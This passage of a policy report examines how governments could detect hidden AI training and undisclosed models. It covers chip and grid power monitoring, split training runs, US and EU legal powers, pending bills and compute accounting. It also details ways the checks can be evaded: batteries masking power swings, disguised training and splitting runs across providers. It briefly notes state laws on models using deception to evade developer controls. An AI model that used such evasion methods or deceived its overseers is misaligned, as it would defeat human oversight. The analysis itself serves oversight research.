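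The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is good for one chip, but separate monitors on 100,000 chips would together raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of responding to each alarm. Kimpson also found that if the original recordings were incomplete or contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign that it had failed. The AI model in the experiment had 168 million internal numbers, thousands of times fewer than a model with a trillion.

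Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much computation took place. The energy per operation depends on the numerical format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which a power meter measures. In tests on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the most the chips could have done in the format the operator had declared. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster, less precise format. With the most extensive inspection rights they considered, including the right to re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

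### What a meter at the grid connection can detect

Utilities' ordinary billing meters typically record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour, which is too infrequent to show the cycles in power use during training. A 15-minute total averages out about 900 one-second cycles. The grid records and surveys described earlier therefore don't help classify workloads, beyond showing when a site became busier.

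A faster meter in the same place might work. In simulations of a whole data centre, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* found that a meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each covering no more than half a second. With such a meter, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute observations, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With 288 such observations in a day, a site with no training would still produce about three false alarms a day. Combining a day's observations reduced the false-alarm rate to roughly 0.1 per cent per site.

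Observing for a whole day also made disguised training easier to detect. The most effective disguise in the simulations hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, disguising training this way took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. Whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model is unknown.

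The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and had no facility data to check it against. They note that the meter responds to any regular cycle of the right length. A large batch of inference, such as a company running thousands of test questions through a finished model, may repeat the same steps at the same time and look like training.

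Batteries and other storage can remove the power swings of a training run before they reach the grid connection. A data centre may have an ordinary reason to install storage, since grid operators dislike a load that swings by tens of megawatts every second. Inspectors would then have to put their meter between the storage and the chips, which means inside the site and, if each rack has its own storage, close to the machines. Also, if a site has several customers, a single meter at the entrance may show that someone is training, but not who it is or how large the run is.

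### Training split across providers

A customer could try to avoid attention by dividing a training run among several accounts or cloud companies, so that each part looked too small to report. Banks face the same problem with customers who break up large cash deposits. In a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Seferis and Fist asked whether cloud providers could detect split training runs.

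Their answer assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run and that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months. It also assumes that each of these providers identifies its customers, records the measurements described above, and shares reports on large jobs with the others or with a regulator. Most of the measurements already exist, but there is little sharing of reports.

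Providers would first compare each job with limits for total operations, operations per second and the rate of data exchange between machines. A job above all three would count as training, and a job above one or two as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of about 10²⁴ FLOP for a single job, so that the parts of a larger run are still noticed. The next step would be to add up a customer's jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total passed the threshold, an inspector would examine the jobs more closely.

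Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, because a customer can add activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training requires. This is an argument, not an experimental result. They acknowledge that the method fails if the parts of a model can train almost independently. Researchers have already cut the communication between sites about 500-fold, though only for models of up to a billion internal numbers on four servers. Seferis and Fist think even a thousandfold cut would leave visible traffic at frontier scale. In the trillion-number example, it would leave an average of 2 gigabytes per step.

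The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP may be harder to apply than Seferis and Fist expect. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 146 H100s can reach it in 100 days. Dozens of smaller cloud companies could supply that many chips, so the reports would have to come from far more than ten providers. Many ordinary businesses would also pass the limit by running a popular model for their customers. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer training runs, but they assume that only a few companies would need inspecting.

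Shared reports would be useful even if nobody was trying to hide anything. Each of OpenAI's providers has records of only the compute it supplies, so a government would have to combine those records to find the company's total. Finding that total is the first step in comparing a company's compute with its known uses.

### Reinforcement learning

The experiments above did not test reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards successful answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer updates the model. Producing the attempts is inference, so only the updates look like conventional training, and a company may run them on a separate, smaller group of chips.

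A classifier could miss training that alternates between generating attempts and updating the model, even if the company doesn't try to disguise it. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made contained at least one complete update within its five seconds. If a cluster instead spent ten minutes generating attempts and then one minute on updates, a five-second recording at a random moment would miss the updates about ten times out of eleven. Continuous monitoring would do better. Network traffic may also help, because chips that generate attempts regularly need a fresh copy of the changing model, while chips running a public service need one only when the company replaces the model it offers.

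*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being useful for regulation. As the two kinds of work become more alike, measurements may distinguish them less reliably.

A government that could perfectly distinguish training from inference could still miss an unannounced model in use. A model that does research for its developer's own staff can produce the same power pattern as one that answers questions from the public. Customer records may show that a company is running a lot of inference, but not which model it is running or for whom.

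### Companies that run their own data centres

Cloud records are independent evidence only when the provider and the AI company are different firms. This excludes most of the computing at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which together had about 52 per cent of the compute available to the five leading developers in December 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates. Their internal systems contain much the same information as a cloud provider's, but the company being examined keeps those records.

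Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as its own provider, so it could not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. It would have to keep records, but nobody outside the company would compare them with anything.

When an AI company rents a whole data centre, the landlord may supply only space, power and cooling while the company operates the machines. The lease then identifies the company and indicates how much capacity it has, but the landlord may know little more about the work than the electricity bill shows. A landlord that does operate the hardware has the same commercial reasons as any provider to keep its largest customer content.

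Officials could ask a company for readings from the chips it owns. Rahman and Tajdari's results would apply only if the company could not alter those readings. Preventing alteration requires protected hardware and software that Kimpson and colleagues say do not yet exist. An external probe avoids that problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect it would require physical access to the machines and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

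## What a government may lawfully collect and combine

No American agency holds all the records described so far. Utilities keep the meter readings, county and state offices keep the permits, chip designers and server makers keep the invoices, and cloud providers keep the customer accounts. Several federal agencies hold other records, such as import entries at customs, export licences at the Commerce Department and company accounts at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Estimating one AI company's capacity requires combining these records, but a law that lets an agency collect a record often restricts what else the agency may do with it.

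### Scattered records and confidentiality agreements

Companies publish little that could replace these records. Maksimov reports in *Information Is Power* that Eric Masanet and colleagues examined 13 major operators of AI data centres in 2024 and found that only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from that of the rest of the business. A company like Amazon can publish a single total that includes its warehouses and grocery stores.

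Secrecy agreements also cover much of the local paperwork. Contracts between data centres and utilities are often confidential, and developers regularly require landowners and public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). These agreements can keep a file from journalists or a neighbouring county, but they do not normally override a subpoena or a statutory reporting duty. They mainly affect a federal investigation by discouraging local officials from volunteering what they know about a project, so investigators have to learn that a file exists before they can demand it.

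Several existing laws would let an agency make that demand.

| Legal power | Who can use it | What it could obtain | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | The president, who has delegated it to the Commerce Department | Reports, records, sworn testimony and inspections | The purpose must relate to national defence |
| Federal energy information laws | EIA | Electricity use and equipment at each site | Statistical surveys carry a promise not to use answers against the company |
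| Clean Air Act, section 114 | Environmental Protection Agency | Generators, fuel and emissions | The purpose must relate to air pollution |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | Federal Trade Commission | Reports on contracts and business relationships | The agency may not publish trade secrets |
| State utility law | State utility commission | Meter data, connection contracts, sometimes tenants | It stops at the state border |

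Federal agencies may generally share what they collect unless another law forbids it. Statistical confidentiality law forbids sharing responses to the EIA's planned data-centre survey, so an official investigating a data centre could not use the most complete federal list of them. That official would find it easier to ask the companies again under a different legal power than to combine existing files.

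The Federal Trade Commission has already collected some of the missing information this way. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Partnership contracts can show which developer is using another company's building. The Defense Production Act grants the broadest power, and the Commerce Department has used it on AI companies too.

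### Federal reporting from 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Companies developing the most powerful models had to describe their training plans, security and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity. Until the department set its own thresholds, the requirements applied at 10²⁶ operations for training a model (10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences) and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster.

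About 50,500 H100s, drawing roughly 62 MW of IT power, reach the cluster threshold in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would reach the training-run threshold in 29 days. Reaching the cluster threshold in 16-bit arithmetic takes twice as many chips. The order did not specify which format to use, so a company with 70,000 H100s could have argued either that it had to report or that it did not.

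Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to keep the armed forces supplied. The act lets the president obtain information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that makers of military equipment increasingly depend on AI models, so the government needs to know who can build such models and how reliable and secure the models are. Critics of the order replied that a law about defence production was a poor basis for overseeing commercial software, and no court settled the question.

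The bureau sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024, and in September it proposed to make the reporting permanent. Every quarter, a company would have reported any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

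This rule would have come closer than any other American measure to showing whether a company had a hidden model. It used compute to decide who had to report, and required test results as evidence of capability. The duty to report began with the training run, so a company could not have avoided it by keeping the model internal. "Training" also included later stages such as reinforcement learning. The proposal covered the owners of clusters as well as AI developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) names cloud providers among those who would report. Officials could have compared, say, Oracle's account of a building with OpenAI's account of what it trained there.

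The rule relied on companies to notify the government and included no routine check against electricity or chip-sales records. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed adding a routine check. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive continuing reports on whether chips were in use, and inspectors would later check that the reports matched the machines. Companies that refused would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield would have preferred to regulate capabilities directly, but noted that governments often learn about these only after training, whereas a company knows in advance roughly how much compute a training run will take.

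President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left the underlying statute, the Defense Production Act, in place. A later president could order the same survey again if Congress has renewed the relevant part of the act, as it must do periodically. That part also bars publication of the answers unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence.

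### State laws and the bills before Congress

The states filled some of the gap with transparency laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes state bills moving away from liability and towards published safety protocols, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds regulators in several places converging on the same approach. These laws use training compute to identify the companies they cover but do not require those companies to report how much compute they have.

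California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and manage risks from using models internally. They also send the state's emergency office the quarterly summaries mentioned at the start, which can leave out the number of unreleased models.

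New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now closely follows the Californian law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), compared with 15 days in California. Under both laws, incidents include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This can happen long before release. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but from 2028 it also requires an annual independent audit and is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may be able to examine internal models that the developer has described to the state only in summary.

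Three bills before Congress would go further, though none is law.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Compute or capability | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Compute decides who is covered; reports concern capability and risk | Yes, in summaries of risk |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | As in California | Yes, in frameworks and some incident reports |
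| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar to California | Yes, where the developer's framework covers them |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 and since revised | Capability, through independent evaluators | The original text covered risks from development, storage and use |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Capability, through approval before release | The licence applies only at release |
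| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Capability, with possible limits on compute | Yes, through tests before internal use |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill that tied coverage to a company's spending on AI research (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A spending test could cover a well-funded company with nothing on sale, which a revenue test would miss. The original bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's storage and use of a model as well as its deployment (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The original bill also allowed the government to suspend a model's development (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). The revised version is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards,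 according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service). It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a company that never intended to release its best model would have no reason to apply.

The SAFE AI Act would cover that company. The outline its sponsors released in November includes safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that under the later draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal and external deployment. The Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),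 could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop a model.

Compute is the easiest of those inputs to measure. If CAISI set such a limit, it would have to find out how much compute each company was using, and electricity, chip and cloud records would become evidence of compliance. The other two bills would need those records much less, because evaluators would already have access to the model. But most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, and one Republican has backed it so far.

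A federal law could also leave officials with less information if it replaced stronger state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the federal draft that led to the FRONTIER Act might override three state laws on frontier developers. None of the three current bills would override stronger state rules.

Outside pressure has increasingly focused on how companies use their AI models internally. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate to require independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Developers use their unreleased models mostly for such research.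 The White House has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report.

### Undisclosed models and federal testing

*Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, argues that two federal policies from June 2026 overlook the strongest models because companies have not yet announced them. Former Trump administration officials founded the institute.

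Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, created the voluntary review under which OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agencies including the National Security Agency are to develop classified tests to identify models with notable hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. If a company plans to keep a model to itself, there is no sharing date to determine when that period starts. The order mentions determining whether models "under development" qualify, but the institute finds it unclear whether this would include government access to those models, or at what stage.

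The second policy began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two named Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had learned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. The department lifted the controls in stages by the end of the month. According to reports the institute cites, a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls, although it was presumably at least as capable.

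The institute estimates that in early 2026 companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones, which is less than California's quarterly reporting period. A company could finish a model just after sending one summary, use it for two months and release it before the next was due. The institute expects the lead to grow as companies give selected partners access before public releases. It also points to Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which has never released a model. A company with no product is unlikely to earn the $500 million at which California's duties on internal use apply.

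To close the gap, the institute suggests three options: extending the voluntary review to undisclosed models, making access to them compulsory, or requiring periodic reports on what they can do. Under each, the duty would begin when a model matched or beat the company's best existing score on the government's tests. The company would have to run those tests and report the result itself, so a dishonest company could delay them. Unlike access alone, the reports could include how much compute a company devotes to its undisclosed models, and officials could compare that figure with its cloud providers' records.

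### Subpoenas, searches and the privacy of a company

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officials usually need a warrant to search. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank customer had no protected expectation of privacy in records that belonged to the bank. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, covers much of the evidence discussed here, because a utility's bills and a server maker's invoices are those companies' own records. In 2012 a federal appeals court applied it to electricity records, enforcing a subpoena against an Alaskan cooperative for the consumption records of three homes despite the cooperative's policy of keeping customer information private.

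Later cases have narrowed the doctrine, mostly to protect people in their homes and private lives. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court ruled that using a device not in general public use to learn details of a home's interior is a search. The agents had also used the suspect's electricity bills, and the ruling did not forbid that.

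A data centre has much less protection against such cameras than a home does. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a 2,000-acre chemical plant from the air without a warrant. It said the government has more freedom to inspect commercial property than homes, though it suggested that using highly sophisticated surveillance equipment might require a warrant. Counting cooling fans in commercial satellite images is very close to what the Court allowed. The government could probably also use a thermal camera to measure heat from turbines standing outdoors, but it is less clear that it could lawfully use an instrument able to reconstruct the work of individual chips through a wall.

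*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone-location records from mobile phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, because such records give a detailed history of a person's movements and nobody can realistically avoid creating them. It called the decision narrow and left the rule for ordinary business records unchanged. Records of a company's chip or electricity purchases don't reveal anyone's movements or family life, so *Carpenter* gives the company little protection. Cloud records are more sensitive because a large provider's files also describe many individual users.

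The closest case to metering a data centre's electricity involved homes in Naperville, Illinois, where the city's own utility installed smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that this was a search, because the readings could reveal what residents were doing at home. But it found the search reasonable because the city was running an electricity grid, not investigating crime, and the intrusion was small. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or the police had easier access to them.

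That ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, which have some of the country's largest AI data centres. Its reasoning depends on the privacy of the home, so it would not stop a state from collecting 15-minute readings at a commercial site. The warning may matter more, because a meter that takes two readings a second to detect training has no ordinary billing purpose, and a company could argue that officials had turned a utility service into an investigation. The company would be trying to protect its trade secrets, which courts take seriously but usually protect by restricting disclosure, not by keeping the information from the government.

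Companies have some constitutional protection. Under *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), an agency can demand a company's records just to check that it is obeying the law, if the agency has the authority, the demand is specific enough and the records are relevant. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on the spot. It held that a business must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review such a demand before it faces a penalty. Reporting rules can easily allow for that review. Continuous monitoring inside a data centre would be harder to do lawfully, because the Court has recognised only four industries with so little expectation of privacy that inspectors may arrive without a warrant: liquor, firearms, mining and scrapyards. Congress would have to write clear limits into any inspection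 law, or make consent a condition of a licence.

Statutes restrict access to cloud records more than the Constitution does. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a provider that sells computing to the public generally may not give customer records to the government voluntarily, even if an official asks. Officials can obtain a customer's name, payment details and length of service with a subpoena. They usually need a court order for more detailed records, such as measurements of how the customer used the machines, and generally need a warrant for the customer's stored files. A new reporting law could change these rules for large AI customers.

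### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

The federal government's last attempt to measure a computing industry's electricity use quickly failed on procedural grounds. In January 2024 the EIA began an emergency survey of 82 cryptocurrency mining companies. It estimated that miners were using between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of American electricity, and it required the companies to report monthly figures for each site.

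The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires an agency to consult the public and then get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more companies the same questions. The EIA used the act's emergency exception, arguing that a rising bitcoin price could lead miners to use more power while cold weather was straining the grid.

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in federal court in Texas in February. They argued that there was no emergency and that the survey would expose confidential business information. A judge temporarily blocked the survey the next day, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win. Within about a week the EIA settled, agreeing to end the survey, destroy all the answers it had received and allow 60 days of public comment on any replacement.

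The EIA lost its data on miners' electricity use because it had skipped the public consultation. The court did not decide that the data was private or that the EIA lacked the power to ask for it. The need for consultation helps to explain why the EIA's new data-centre survey is moving slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security had planned a quicker route for its AI reports, which it would have collected under a standing approval for surveys of defence industries, according to the Federal Register. A government that suspected one company of hiding a model would be quicker still, because it doesn't need the budget office's approval to question a single company.

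### The European Union's two reporting duties

European law already requires both kinds of information that American officials lack, but collects them separately. Under the EU's 2023 energy efficiency directive, data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report their electricity use, IT power, water and waste heat every year, with exceptions for defence. On the earlier assumptions, 500 kW would run about 410 H100s, half the threshold in the proposed American survey, which would also be annual. The public sees only national and EU-wide totals.

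The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the 50,500 H100s in the earlier example would pass it in about three days. Developers must also evaluate what these models can do and keep records of the compute, time and energy used in training, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

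European law therefore requires information about both compute and capability, and the developer may have to notify the Commission before training is over. But the duties apply to companies that put models on the European market. According to the act's preamble, they should not apply to a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. An American company that kept its strongest model for its own research in Texas could argue that it had no obligations to the AI Office for that model. The Commission would also need to know which developer had rented which machines before it could check the energy reports, which cover buildings, against the notifications, which cover models.

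## Comparing a company's total compute with its known uses

Suppose officials do get an AI company's electricity, chip and cloud records into one office. They could then try compute accounting, which means checking that the company's known uses of compute add up to the compute it has:

unexplained remainder = total compute − compute serving paying customers − compute used for declared training

The compute left after subtracting known uses includes whatever the company uses for ordinary research, as well as any it uses to train or run a hidden model at its own sites. Officials can therefore learn something from this remainder only if they can measure it well and know how large it would be at a company with no hidden model.

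### Compute accounting at a declared data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the check in detail. The paper is mainly about treaties, but the inspected party can be a private company. The company declares its large clusters and the work it has done on them. Inspectors confirm that it did that work, then check whether the work accounts for nearly all the chips' time. They could make this comparison in three ways.

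| Method | How inspectors measure total compute | How they measure declared use | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient use | Hours that chips were active | Declared operations, divided by the rate a well-run chip would achieve | The company's real efficiency |
| Estimate operations from power | Power readings, converted into operations | Declared operations, plus an allowance for calculations that chips repeat | The conversion from power to operations |
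| Match activity patterns | Hours that chips were active | Hours in which power use and data traffic look as the declared work should | Undeclared work that looks like declared work |

The earlier 100 MW example shows how much the assumed utilisation matters. Its 82,000 H100s ran for 90 days, or about 177 million chip-hours, at 40 per cent utilisation. Inspectors who assumed 50 per cent would calculate that the declared training needed only 142 million chip-hours. The other 35 million, a fifth of the total, would look unexplained even though the company had hidden nothing. If inspectors assumed 40 per cent and the company achieved 50, the declared training would seem to account for every chip-hour, but the company would have the equivalent of 16,000 H100s to spare for 90 days.

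Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume a company runs its chips at high efficiency, so that it cannot gain unaccounted compute by running them better than expected. To limit false alarms, inspectors would base the assumed efficiency on what similar clusters achieve, and could help the company reach it. The assumption could be far off, because utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the work and the hardware.

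These methods need far more access than a utility or cloud provider could give. Inspectors would need meters on the equipment that feeds each server, with seals or cameras to reveal tampering. They would also need the company's models, code, training data and usage data to re-run parts of the declared work. Because these are the company's most valuable secrets, inspectors would need technology that keeps them confidential during the check, such as a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that reveals little more than whether the check passed. Much of this technology does not exist yet or has had little testing.

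Interviews with staff could begin sooner. Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of employees, and Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff check the parts of a declaration that relate to their own work, including how the company divides compute among projects. A company could still keep a secret by sharing it only with a small, loyal group.

The scheme is meant for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and its designers warn that smaller deployments could fall within the power sensors' margin of error. Even work of that size would be hard to rule out at the largest companies. By the estimate given earlier, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so inspectors would have to account for 99.4 per cent of its compute to rule out an undeclared use of 10,000 of them.

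### How companies divide their compute

Without that access, officials have to use a company's spending to judge how much compute its research normally takes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Both figures include experiments and the final training runs that produce finished models.

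The estimate relies on press reports, and the 2025 figure was a projection. The 2024 figure also depends on a guess about accounting. It adds $3 billion for training to a $1 billion annual charge for research hardware, which Epoch AI doubled because it assumed that OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over two years. If OpenAI spreads the cost over four years, the total rises from $5 billion to $7 billion.

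Final training runs account for little of this. Epoch AI uses $200 million as the cost of pre-training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in one calculation, and elsewhere suggests somewhat less than $500 million. Even the higher figure is a tenth of the 2024 research total. A final run can also shrink while research grows. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because new post-training methods could match the older model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. But OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included.

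Epoch AI has also compared three developers' research spending with their cost of serving customers. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese companies that had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Research as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
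| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. At all three companies, research used more compute than serving customers did, whereas older industry-wide estimates had put inference at 60 to 90 per cent of compute. An official who applied the industry average to one of these companies would find a large amount of compute that seemed unaccounted for but was the company's normal research.

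Anthropic published more recent totals in its accounts before selling shares in November 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports a cost of $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, or 58 per cent of revenue. These totals cover both research and serving customers.

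Revenue soon becomes an unreliable way to separate a company's customer compute from its other uses, because the ratio of customer compute to revenue can change quickly. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 cents on compute for customers for every dollar they paid, by the figures in the table. At that rate, its revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 would imply $7.0 billion of customer compute. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the filing that all compute, research included, came to 48 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, or about $5.6 billion, which would leave minus $1.4 billion for everything else. Anthropic was evidently spending much less on compute per dollar of revenue by then, so a ratio less than a year old was already useless.

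Better operating figures would help. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the filing omits the number of tokens Anthropic's models processed for customers. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that models process, and Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token. The filing also omits how much of Anthropic's contracted computing capacity suppliers have delivered and how much is in use. American securities rules already require oil and gas producers to report their output and production costs, and Strauss and O'Reilly want similar disclosures from AI companies. The disclosures are meant for investors, but an official could also use the token counts to estimate customer compute without relying on prices.

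The total is uncertain too, because companies rent compute from one another. According to SpaceX's share-offering document, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX is training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting capacity there and at the first Colossus to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. An official who attributed all the compute at both sites to SpaceX would find a large amount with no known use and would underestimate Anthropic's total. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so the correct split between them could change within a quarter.

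Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes converting OpenAI's annual power figures into chip numbers by assuming that the chips the company gained each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Payments to suppliers offer a rough check. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI reportedly had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. But officials can use a payment to work out how many chips a company rented only if they know the price and can exclude anything else the payment covered.

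### Why a large remainder is normal

If OpenAI had declared a single $500 million training run in 2024, about $4.5 billion of its research compute would have remained unexplained. Researchers try ideas on small models before starting a large run, and many of those ideas fail. They also use existing models to generate training data and test new models. Engineers use the company's models to write code. None of this computing serves customers or appears in a declaration of final training runs.

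Some of the remainder is idle capacity. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Strauss and O'Reilly explain, so chips can arrive before there are customers for them. A company may also use the same chips for different work during the day. Anthropic schedules training around its customers' peak hours, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A slow week for sales could therefore raise the share of compute used for research even if the company's plans had not changed.

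A company may also openly plan to increase its internal use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that improves AI. Officials would expect a company with such a plan to run its best models internally on a growing number of chips. They could not treat this growth as a sign of concealment, even though a company with a hidden model would do the same.

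### How the errors add up

Suppose a company has an estimated 1,000 MW of IT power, and officials know exactly that customers use 500 MW and declared training uses 200 MW, leaving 300 MW unaccounted for. If the estimate of the total is right only within a factor of 1.4, the margin given earlier for satellite and permit evidence, the true total could be anywhere from about 714 to 1,400 MW. The remainder could then be as little as 14 MW or as much as 700 MW. A hidden 10 MW project would be 1 per cent of the estimated total, while the range of possible totals is about 686 MW wide, almost 70 times the project's power.

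Errors partly cancel when a company has several sites. If the 1,000 MW were spread equally over ten sites with independent errors, the estimated total would be within about 11 per cent of the true figure four times out of five, which is still 110 MW in either direction. In practice the errors would cancel less, because analysts apply the same cooling model and similar assumptions to every site.

Better evidence narrows the range. In the table below, only the first row uses a published error margin. The second assumes that officials have accurate meters but misjudge customer use by 20 per cent, and the third assumes that a company's job records are accurate to 2 per cent of its total compute.

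| Evidence | Error in the remainder | Hidden use that officials could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Up to about 400 MW | Several hundred megawatts |
| Meters at every site, with estimates of customer use | About 100 MW | About 100 MW |
| The company's records of each job, checked against meters | About 20 MW | About 20 MW |

The first two rows are optimistic because they assume officials know how much ordinary research to expect. They are also averages, so a job that used 100 MW for nine days would add only 10 MW to a 90-day average.

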